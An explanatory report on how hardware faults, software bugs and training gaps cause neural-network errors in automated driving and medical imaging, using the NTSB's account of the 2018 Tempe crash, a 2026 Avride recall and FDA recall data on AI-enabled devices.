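# Hardware faults and the reliability of neural networks in automated driving and medical imaging

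## What a hardware fault in a neural network is, and why it can endanger people

A hardware fault is a defect or disturbance in the physical parts of a computer, such as a worn transistor, a badly made connection, or a memory cell whose contents a stray particle has changed. Neural networks run on chips, so these faults affect them too. The faults often have little effect. But neural networks now help to steer vehicles and read medical scans, where a wrong number inside a chip can cause a car not to brake for a pedestrian or a tumour to go untreated.

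A neural network is a long calculation whose constants come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Those constants are the network's weights, and an image network typically has millions of them. Running the finished network on a new input is inference. In the convolutional networks common in image work, as Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues explain in *Dependability of Alternative Computing Paradigms for Machine Learning*, the image passes through a sequence of layers. Most layers multiply the incoming numbers by weights, add up the products and put each sum through a simple function. For a single output number this comes to

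y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are weights, b is one more stored constant, and f is often just "replace anything negative by zero". The y's are activations (papers on fault injection often call them "neurons"), and they become the x's of the next layer. Some layers also shrink the data, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, a step known as max-pooling. At the end comes a list of probabilities, a set of labelled boxes around objects, or a label for every pixel of a scan.

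Processing one image can take billions of multiplications, so neural networks usually run on a graphics processor (GPU) or a purpose-built accelerator, which has many small arithmetic units working in parallel. The weights are stored in memory, and the activations pass through registers and caches, which are small, fast stores close to the arithmetic units. A fault can occur in any of these parts.

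A neural network can lose a limited number of neurons and still work properly, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023). Researchers have often argued that networks are inherently fault-tolerant because they spread work over many redundant parts. On a real chip, however, one processing element computes many neurons in turn, so a single broken element produces many wrong activations.

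### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, largely following *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal value it causes, and a failure is wrong behaviour of the system. For example, a neutron disturbing a memory cell is a fault, the altered activation that results is an error, and the car not braking when it should is a failure.

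Many errors never cause a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, the system may have enough redundancy to absorb the error, or it may overwrite the wrong value before using it or never use it at all. Neural networks have many steps that can remove an error. If a disturbance changes a sum from −2 to −7, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero outputs 0 in both cases. If max-pooling compares a corrupted 0.3 with a correct 0.9, it discards the corrupted value. But an error that makes an activation very large passes through both steps, so the number of errors alone is a poor measure of danger.

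Errors that do get through come in two forms. A detected uncorrectable error (DUE) is one that the system notices but cannot correct, such as a program crash or an output that is not a number. Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong output with no error signal. A program crash in a moving car is dangerous, but designers can plan for it with a backup computer or a controlled stop, which silent corruption would not trigger.

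A hardware fault is not always dangerous. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) put GPUs in a neutron beam while the chips ran object detectors and image classifiers. They called a silent corruption tolerable if the numbers in the last layer changed but the detected objects stayed the same, and critical if the detection or classification changed. In the worst case, 61% of the errors were critical.

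Those experiments used GPUs of the Kepler and Volta generations, which are now old. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) imitated permanent faults on the newer H100 during 7,664 training runs of language models. Training mostly survived infrequent faults, but faults in certain circuits and number formats ruined it even at moderate rates. The percentages don't carry over between language-model training and pedestrian detection, but in both, some faults do much more harm than others.

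### What goes wrong inside the chip

Transient faults, or soft errors, leave the hardware undamaged. Radiation is their main cause in well-designed chips. Texas Instruments' *soft error rate faqs* gives the background flux of cosmic neutrons as about 13 per square centimetre per hour at sea level, and up to 26,000 at flight altitude. Occasionally a neutron hits an atom in the chip and releases enough charge to turn a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Alpha particles from trace impurities in the chip's materials do the same. Purer materials reduce the alpha particles, but neutrons are very hard to shield against. Chips that run at low voltage are more sensitive, because a smaller charge separates a 0 from a 1.

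Writing new data into the cell clears the error. The network overwrites an activation almost at once, as it moves on to the next image. But a system normally loads the weights at start-up and afterwards only reads them, so a flipped bit in a weight can affect every image until something reloads the network. The word "transient" describes only the disturbance, since the error it leaves may last for hours.

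Permanent faults are lasting damage to the hardware. Engineers often model them as a bit stuck at 0 or 1, regardless of what the circuit writes to it. Tyagi and colleagues attribute them to manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, to weak structures that fail early in a chip's life, and to ageing, which slowly degrades transistors and wiring.

Intermittent faults come and go. A chip's clock gives each signal a fixed time to settle, with a small margin. A slightly degraded transistor reduces that margin, and at some voltages or clock speeds the circuit then reads the wrong value. Tyagi and colleagues treat such faults as permanent defects that show only under certain conditions. Avižienis and colleagues used "intermittent" more broadly, to include transient faults and hard-to-reproduce design flaws. Whether a fault shows can also depend on the data. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026),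 in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from a large production cluster and found that chips could pass general stress tests and then fail on particular training inputs.

Engineers state the rate of such events in failures in time (FIT), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. In an example from Intel's *SEU Mitigation User Guide* (2024), a chip with 5,000 FIT has one event per 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years of continuous running. FIT rates add up across devices, so a fleet of 10,000 cars with one such chip each would have an event every 20 hours while all of them were running. The "failures" in Intel's example are upsets in the chip, many of which never become failures in the sense used above.

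Sources disagree about which physical cause matters most. Texas Instruments puts the soft error rate many times above the rate of all lasting hardware failures combined, and *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025) likewise names cosmic-ray soft errors as the primary cause of silent corruption. But Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), reporting from Google's data centres in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 chips in every million have manufacturing defects that the tests missed, at least ten times the industry's published targets, and that about 1,000 in every million produce silent corruption. The median known bad processor gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks, which is far above the rate for radiation.

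Both accounts can be right, because radiation causes rare errors in every chip, while defects cause repeated errors in about one chip in a thousand. Averaged over Google's whole fleet, the defects would cause roughly 820 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours (0.001 × 820,000, treating the median as the mean). This average is far too high for the 999 sound chips in every thousand and far too low for the defective one. The average FIT of a fleet of vehicles can be misleading in the same way.

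The Google figures also come from data-centre chips. Automotive chips go through their own qualification tests, which cover −40 to 150 °C in the strictest grade, and a car exposes them to heat and vibration that a data centre does not. Applying the one-in-a-thousand figure to cars or hospital workstations would be a guess.

### One missed pedestrian, three explanations

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at dusk and a woman steps off the kerb. Normally the network would put a box around her with a confidence of 0.8, and the car's software would pass on every box with a confidence above 0.5. This time the list of boxes does not include one for her.

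A random hardware fault could do this, for example if a particle flips a bit in an activation and her score drops to 0.1. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) found that a single flipped bit could make the object detectors of the day lose up to about 90% of their correct detections in an image. Such faults have to be addressed in the hardware or close to it. Designers can use error-correcting memory, repeat the calculation, or compare the results of two chips, and a workshop can replace a permanently damaged chip.

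A software bug could produce the same list. For example, the code that merges overlapping boxes might wrongly delete her box because it overlaps the box of a parked van. The chip would have carried out its instructions correctly, so replacing it would not help. Every car with that version of the software would have the same bug, and the manufacturer would have to correct the code.

The chip and the code may also both work as designed, but the trained network gives a low score to a person in a dark coat at dusk, perhaps because the training images contained too few such people. The remedy is better training data, an additional sensor, or a rule that keeps the car off the road in such light. Ruospo and colleagues point out that no such model is 100% accurate even without a fault, which makes the effects of faults harder to measure. If a fault lowers a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 88%,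 somebody has to decide whether that is still acceptable.

Automotive engineers treat this last case under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. ISO 21448 covers SOTIF, while ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which deals with malfunctions in chips or code. Avižienis and colleagues had already considered the case in which a system meets its specification but still behaves unacceptably. They attributed the fault to the specification and conceded that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

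Which safeguard is worth paying for depends on the cause of the error. Running the same network on two identical chips and comparing their outputs will catch most flipped bits, since a particle is very unlikely to corrupt both chips in the same way. If the cause is the bug or the training, both chips will leave the woman out, and the comparison will not reveal the error. Avižienis and colleagues note more generally that duplicate channels of identical design cope with physical faults, while reproducible design faults require channels designed separately by different people.

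After an accident, investigators can try to identify the cause by replaying the recorded camera frame on a fault-free computer. If the network now detects the woman, a hardware fault is the most likely cause, although some software bugs depend on timing or load and also disappear on replay. If the network still misses her, the cause is a bug or the network itself, and running an independent implementation of the same network can help determine which. Both tests require the exact input, and a transient fault leaves no damage for investigators to find.

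Even permanent defects are hard to diagnose. Mitra and colleagues call separating hardware defects from software bugs "a daunting task", and vendors could not reproduce any problem in 36% of the suspect chips that Google returned to them for analysis. Zheng and colleagues had more success when they replayed the same workload and data that had triggered the problem, whereas the usual synthetic benchmarks missed over 60% of the defective devices.

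A log without fault messages therefore cannot rule out silent corruption, which by definition leaves no message. But a clean log is not evidence of corruption either. When a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its driving system had reported no sensor or system failure, which does not show that silent corruption took place.

### The car acts at once, the scan usually waits for a reader

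An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within set conditions, often with nobody checking its output, whereas driver assistance requires human supervision. At 50 km/h a car covers nearly 14 metres a second. If its cameras deliver 20 frames a second, the car travels about 70 centimetres during one corrupted frame, and the network may well detect a missed pedestrian in the next. If a corrupted weight makes the network miss her for two seconds, the car travels 28 metres. A safety driver, where there is one, would have to notice the error within those two seconds, with no warning from the system. False detections are also risky, since a phantom obstacle can make a car brake hard in traffic.

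A medical scan does not change while it is being analysed, so a clinician can run the analysis again. The clinician also usually looks at the image as well as the software's output, and has minutes or hours to do so rather than fractions of a second. These checks protect well against absurd results, such as a hundred lesions marked on a healthy lung, which a radiologist will not believe, but much less well against plausible ones. If the software fails to mark a tumour, its output looks the same as it would for a scan with nothing to mark, and the clinician may overlook the tumour too, or may trust the software and look less carefully.

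Unlike a car's video, a medical scan also has no next frame that could correct the mistake. The mistake may be discovered only when the patient returns with symptoms, long after a transient fault has disappeared. If the fault is a defective chip in a server that handles a whole hospital's scans, later patients may get wrong results too.

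## What the Tempe test crash revealed about safety assurance

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, was fitted with Uber's own experimental automated driving system (ADS). The ADS was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it went wrong. The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a US agency that investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them.

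The woman was crossing outside a crosswalk, and her blood contained enough methamphetamine to suggest impaired judgement. But the road was dry and lit, nothing blocked the view, and the car was within the 45 mph limit. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away.

### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified every detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that class and from the object's earlier positions (its tracking history). A vehicle in a lane, for instance, would normally get the goal of driving along that lane. An object classified as "other" got no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

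Whenever the software changed an object's class, it dropped the object's tracking history and treated it as newly detected, with a position but no velocity estimate. The timeline below is based on the NTSB's.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, which measures distance with laser light) | Stationary |
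| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

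The software changed its label for the pedestrian at least seven times in under four and a half seconds. Even a steady label might not have been enough. When the software kept "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to estimate her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do, but she was walking across it. A steady "pedestrian" label might have led to the right prediction, but the software never gave her that label, and it could not assign anyone the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators trained for jaywalkers and told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

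At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman on the right. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency, meaning a situation that called for harder braking than Uber allowed. It then began what Uber called action suppression, holding back from braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but without alerting the operator. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no danger. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, as the software started a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

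### How much braking could have achieved

Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, at 5 m/s³. The results below are calculated from the board's figures and are not the board's own findings.

At 1.2 seconds the car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and since it slowed only a little before the impact, about 22 metres remained. The distance needed to stop from speed v at a constant deceleration a is

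v² / 2a = 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

so the car could not have stopped in time at the permitted 7 m/s². Uber had designed the software to brake at the maximum only if this would prevent the collision. If it could not, the car would slow down gently and leave the rest to the operator. But braking that falls 5 metres short still removes most of the speed. After 22 metres at 7 m/s² the car would have been moving at

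√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s

or about 18 mph instead of 39, with roughly a fifth of the energy. She would also have had about 0.4 seconds more to walk clear.

This calculation ignores the jerk limit, which changes the result a lot. At 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², which is longer than the car had. The impact speed would then have been 32 to 35 mph, depending on whether one counts the light braking already under way for a right turn ahead. After the crash Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. The car could brake harder than either limit allowed. Police tests at the site measured average braking of 0.92 g, enough to stop in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly, though real brakes take time to do so.

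The car covered nearly 19 of the 22 metres during action suppression. Even full braking at 7 m/s² after suppression ended would have reduced the impact speed only to about 37 mph.

The emergency rules mattered so much because the software detected the danger so late. When it first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was nearly 50 metres from her. At its speed, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within both of Uber's braking limits, so it could have stopped before reaching her without emergency braking if the software had determined then that she was crossing.

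### The safeguards that were missing

Uber's automated driving system was unfinished, and the NTSB accepted that such a system will make mistakes. In the board's view, the danger of testing it on public roads depends on what other safeguards are in place to catch those mistakes.

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched both off whenever its own automated driving system was in control, because the Uber and Volvo radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on which commands would take priority, and left Volvo's system on during automated driving.

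Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's path and walking speed. The brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk past safely, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in a favourable result and assumed ideal sensors, and the pedestrian feature only worked up to 43 mph, which was about the car's speed. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

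Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet to make note-taking easier. This change let Uber run more cars with the same staff. A second person could have seen the hazard and might also have stopped the driver from watching television.

The remaining operator was streaming a show on her phone throughout the trip. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, the last time from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to brake or steer.

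Uber had a camera pointed at every operator and could have detected phone use, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company knew that some operators broke its phone rule, because it caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, although she had completed the route 73 times. An operator who has seen the car handle a road that many times has little reason to expect trouble on the next trip, and investigators also cited decades of research showing that people are poor at watching automation for rare failures and get worse at it as the automation improves.

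Uber also had little in place that might have caught these problems on paper. Its self-driving group employed over 1,000 people but had no corporate safety plan or safety division. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets US vehicle safety standards, had none for automated driving systems. It invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment covering 12 topics, but submission was voluntary and the agency did not evaluate the assessments. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. *Regulators, Mount Up* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) quoted Ensar Becic, who led the NTSB's work on the car's automation, as saying that some assessments had a good amount of detail while others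 "read like marketing brochures". Arizona did not require developers to file anything with the state if they kept a person in the car.

### The verdict, and what became of the recommendations

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed first were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight last. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, refused to call the crash an accident because it was "predictable and avoidable".

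That order is debatable. The operator broke a clear rule, and an attentive person would probably have prevented the death. But she was also the only safeguard Uber had left in place, and people are known to be bad at monitoring automated systems. The board addressed its recommendations to organisations rather than operators. It asked NHTSA to make the self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require an application with a risk plan before testing, and to have experts review it. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to urge other states to do the same, and Uber to finish building a safety management system.

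In a letter of 6 March 2020, NHTSA (2020) declined the NTSB's recommendation to require disclosure. It said that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to transparency and safety, and that a requirement would not be appropriate at that time. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety* explains that US law obliges the transport department to answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing but not to carry them out. The NTSB continued to press the point in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), which included risk-management requirements for road testing and state oversight as two of eight issues it called foundational.

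As of August 2026, the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* listed the recommendation to the administrators' association as closed in December 2020 and the one to Uber as closed in April 2024, by which time another developer had bought Uber's self-driving group. "Closed" means that the board has stopped pursuing a recommendation, whether or not anyone has carried it out. The two recommendations to NHTSA had no closing date, and the status of Arizona's two was unclear. In September 2026, the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still stated that there were no federal risk-management requirements for testing an ADS on public roads and that NHTSA did not evaluate the voluntary self-assessments, a federal gap the board had described in 2019.

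### Test vehicles and driver assistance

News reports often group the Tempe crash with deaths in cars that have driver assistance. In May 2016, for example, Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla went under a tractor-trailer crossing his lane. He had set Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to 74 mph. According to New Equipment Digest, he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

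In both crashes, a person failed to watch a machine that worked well most of the time. But Brown was a customer using driver assistance, while in Tempe a company was testing an ADS with a paid employee as the safeguard. The NTSB makes different recommendations for each. For driver assistance, it asks manufacturers to monitor the driver's attention better and to stop the system from working in conditions it was not designed for. For test vehicles, it asks for risk plans that someone outside the company reviews.

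The test-vehicle crashes in the board's summary are Tempe and a 2017 collision in Las Vegas involving an automated shuttle, in which nobody was injured. Tempe is the fatal test crash with a detailed public record, but the summary can't show that there have been no others, because the board investigates only a small share of road crashes.

### The same safeguard in 2026

Much road testing still relies on a human monitor as the main safeguard, and a recent case suggests that this safeguard can achieve little. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a start-up testing about 200 automated cars, some of which carried paying passengers in Dallas through Uber's ride-hailing service. The agency's opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), reports 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with property damage and one alleged minor injury. In every crash, the automated driving system was in control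 and an operator was in the driver's seat.

NHTSA reviewed video of each crash. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow down for slow or stopped traffic, and hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. The agency wrote that this behavior might indicate too much assertiveness and too little competence.

Avride filed a recall of 223 units on 19 August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company stated that its software could steer a car into an adjacent lane without yielding to the traffic there. Avride attributed the problem to situations in which the ADS "may execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", and said the movement could come with so little warning that the operator had no time to prevent a collision. The operator in Tempe had time to react but was not looking, whereas even an attentive operator could do little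 about a sudden movement of this kind.

Avride cited 21 incidents, while NHTSA had counted 16, and neither document explains the difference. The company said it had fixed the problem with software updates that reached all its cars by 27 April, before the investigation opened. It said a further update, which warns the operator of a collision, would reach the rest of the fleet by the end of August. NHTSA acknowledged the recall a week later in *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026). The recall covers only sideways movements, not the failures to stop for traffic ahead or the collisions with stationary objects, which were also among NHTSA's reasons for investigating.

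### From the crash to the chip

Researchers who study hardware faults in neural networks often cite fatal crashes to show why their work matters, but citing the Tempe crash this way is harder to justify than it looks.

The NTSB traced the crash to design and management choices at Uber, and chips in which no bit ever flipped would not have changed any of them. Uber had written the software to discard the woman's tracking history each time its label for her changed. The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it waited a second before responding and then did not brake hard. Volvo's emergency braking was off, and the operator was watching her phone.

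Uber later reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software, which kept the tracking history and allowed for jaywalkers. The new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. A developer's simulation of its own product is weak evidence, but the result also suggests that the problem lay in the software, since that was what had changed.

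A coincidental hardware fault is also unlikely. The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes. A chip with 5,000 FIT, the figure in Intel's example, has about a 3 in a million chance of any upset in that time (5,000 × 0.65 hours ÷ 1 billion), and most upsets do no harm. Uber's computers had more than one chip, and a defective chip would be far more likely to fail, but the probability would have to be very much higher for a hardware fault to be a serious alternative to an explanation that already accounts for every step.

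And yet the crash is not irrelevant to hardware. Imagine that the software had been good, and that a corrupted weight had made the network miss the woman. The same safeguards would have been missing. Volvo's system had its own radar and did not depend on Uber's computers, so a flipped bit in those computers would not have affected it, but it was off. Nobody sat in the passenger seat. In rough terms,

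risk of harm = (rate of design errors + rate of hardware errors) × chance that nothing catches the error

and by removing safeguards Uber raised the last factor for both kinds of error at once. If Volvo's braking would have caught 17 in 20 such errors, then switching it off made harm nearly seven times as likely (20 ÷ 3), whatever the origin of the error. The 17 in 20 comes from simulated walking paths and isn't a measured probability, so the sevenfold increase is only an illustration.

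Because the software discarded an object's tracking history when its label changed, a flipped bit that changed the label for a single frame would have erased everything the software knew about the object's movement. The software would then have needed further frames to estimate a velocity again, which in the crash took 0.3 seconds after one change of label and 0.1 seconds after another. The effect of a momentary hardware error would thus have lasted beyond the frame in which it occurred. Uber's later design, which keeps the history when the label changes, should tolerate such errors better, although Uber did not adopt it for that reason. Action suppression would have helped with a different error, because its one-second delay filters out a phantom obstacle that a flipped bit creates for a single frame.

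The Tempe crash is relevant to research on hardware faults, but it supports less than researchers sometimes conclude from it. It is a reason to have independent safeguards and software that tolerates brief errors, and a developer can have both without knowing any chip's FIT rate. The case for measuring hardware faults in particular depends on the rate of hardware errors in the formula above, and on whether that rate is more than negligible compared with the rate of design errors. The crash provides no estimate of either rate. It does show that a company can put a car on a public road in a state where a dangerous error of any origin would probably harm a pedestrian.

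### What the car's own log can exclude

The main evidence about hardware from the crash itself is the NTSB's statement that the automated driving system "did not report any sensor or system failures" during the trip. How useful that evidence is depends on which failures the system was able to report.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an operational error in any sensor system, or a system fault such as a data-recording problem, would have made the ADS sound an alert and immediately hand control to the operator. A log with no recorded faults is therefore good evidence against a dead lidar unit or a failed recorder, provided the monitoring itself was working. Investigators also found no mechanical defect, and they found that Uber's record of the car's motion was consistent with separate data from Volvo's control modules.

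About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS alerted the operator that it was disengaging. She took control 3 seconds later and switched it back on 10 seconds after that. The NTSB did not explain why the system disengaged. It may have been routine, since the ADS also disengaged when a car was about to leave the area Uber had mapped, which would be consistent with the absence of reported failures. Nothing in the record links the disengagement to the crash.

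Silent corruption is another matter. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the difference clear:

odds after seeing the log = odds before × (chance of a clean log with the fault ÷ chance of a clean log without it)

The clean log all but rules out a dead lidar unit, because the system would almost certainly have reported it. The log barely changes the odds of a flipped bit in a weight that no check covers, because that fault would almost certainly have gone unreported. Silent corruption of this kind is still doubtful as a factor in the Tempe crash, because it was improbable beforehand and the system's design explains what happened.

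A system that cannot detect when its perception is wrong will not log the error, whether the cause is its training, its code or a faulty chip. In the Tempe crash, Uber's automated driving system failed for more than five seconds to recognise a person in the road ahead. It recorded no failure because every component was doing what Uber had built it to do. Avride said that its software steered into other lanes "with high confidence".

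According to the NTSB's description, the playback that Uber provided only showed recorded sensor and vehicle data. Replaying that night's sensor data on a fault-free computer could have revealed more. Investigators also depended on Uber for much of the recorded data. The NTSB notes that nothing requires automated driving systems to record any parameters of their operation, so investigators of another crash might have less data than they had in Tempe.

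## How errors in medical image analysis reach patients, and what is known about their causes

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second because the car had recorded what its software did. When AI software misreads a medical scan, the public evidence is usually a recall notice or a short report to a regulator, and neither is likely to establish the cause. How much such a record can show depends on where the error arose and whether anyone could have noticed it.

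### From the scanner to the treatment

A patient with a sudden severe headache may have a CT scan. The scanner sends X-rays through her head from many angles, and detectors measure how much radiation gets through. If one detector element keeps giving wrong readings, the image usually has a ring in it. The technologist can recognise the ring and repeat the scan, but this exposes the patient to a second dose of radiation.

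A computer then reconstructs a stack of cross-sections from the measurements. It assigns each point a number for its density, on a scale where water is 0, brain tissue is roughly 40 and fresh blood is roughly 60. A flipped bit could turn a stored 60 into 44, which looks like brain, or into 1,084, which looks like bone. Either error does little harm if it affects only one point, because even a small bleed covers many points.

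An error in a number that applies to the whole image is worse. The image file stores the distance between pixels as text, for example "0.5" millimetres, and one flipped bit can change the 5 into a 7. A growth 20 pixels across would then measure 14 mm instead of 10 mm. The picture would look normal, so a radiologist would probably notice the error only by comparing it with an earlier scan.

Some scanners also use a neural network to remove noise during reconstruction. An error there might smooth away a faint bleed without leaving a ring or streak that would alert the radiologist. The radiologist sees only the finished image, and checking it would mean reconstructing it again from the raw measurements, which hospitals often don't keep for long.

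Next, a network searches the images for abnormalities (detection) or outlines an organ or tumour (segmentation). A wrong value at this stage can hide a finding, add a false one or move an outline. But the images are still correct, so a radiologist who looks at them carefully can find the mistake.

Triage software uses the network's result to decide which scans the radiologist should read first. An error here changes only the order of the queue, and a missing flag goes unnoticed. The radiologist then writes a report for the treating doctor, who may act on it without opening the images. An error in the report may therefore come to light only if it conflicts with the patient's symptoms or other tests.

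### A missed bleed, a shifted outline and a false finding

If the triage tool misses the patient's brain bleed and 20 scans are ahead of hers, each taking six minutes to read, she waits two hours, as she would without the tool. She may wait longer, because the radiologist reads flagged scans first, and three that arrive after hers would add 18 minutes. The radiologist may well still find the bleed, in which case the error only delays the diagnosis. But delay can harm a patient with a brain bleed, and a radiologist who relies on the tool may read an unflagged scan less carefully.

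In radiotherapy planning, the software outlines the tumour, the planner adds a margin to allow for movement, and the beams target the enlarged region. Suppose the tumour is a sphere 30 mm across, the margin is 5 mm, and the software draws the outline 10 mm too far to one side. About 16% of the tumour then lies outside the target, and healthy tissue on the other side gets a dose meant for the tumour. A shift of 5 mm would still leave the whole tumour inside the target, but with no allowance for movement on one side.

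An oncologist normally reviews the outline. A physicist checks the plan, but mainly to confirm that the beams fit the outline, which they will even if the outline is in the wrong place. If the oncologist misses the shift, the machine repeats the error at every session, often for several weeks.

A false finding is usually the least harmful of these errors because the mark shows the radiologist where to check. If the software marks a blood vessel as a possible tumour, for example, the radiologist can look at the spot and reject the finding in perhaps a minute. When the software misses a tumour, there is no mark to prompt a check.

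But a radiologist who rejects a finding has no particular reason to suspect the chip, because doctors often disagree with software that is running on sound hardware. MedTech Dive describes a test of a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in which experts disagreed with the system's findings a third of the time. A defective chip could therefore go on producing wrong findings for weeks.

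### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues compared 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall database in November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate recall, so one problem that affected several devices counts several times. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route.

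They sorted the recalls by the reason the manufacturer gave:

| Reason | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

These categories describe what went wrong for the user but don't give the cause. A diagnostic error could come from a bug, a badly trained network or a faulty circuit, so the counts don't separate hardware faults from software faults. Physical and biochemical hazards can't come from a program alone, so the list must include whole machines that contain some AI, and some of the recalls may be unrelated to it.

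Recalls are also a poor source of evidence about transient faults, because manufacturers recall products to correct problems that many units share. A batch of bad chips could lead to a recall, but a particle that flips a bit in one hospital's computer would not. The study also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so it may have missed some software bugs too.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Nearly all of the devices came through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, under which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The pathway does not normally require clinical data, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). Tests on patients would reveal an inaccurate network much more readily than a rare hardware fault, so the higher odds of a recall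 suggest poor performance as a cause.

It is weak evidence, though, because devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, an even stronger association. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that large public companies more often sell complete scanners, which have more parts that can fail. The analysis adjusted for clinical specialty and year of clearance but not for whether a device included hardware or was only software.

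### Adverse-event reports

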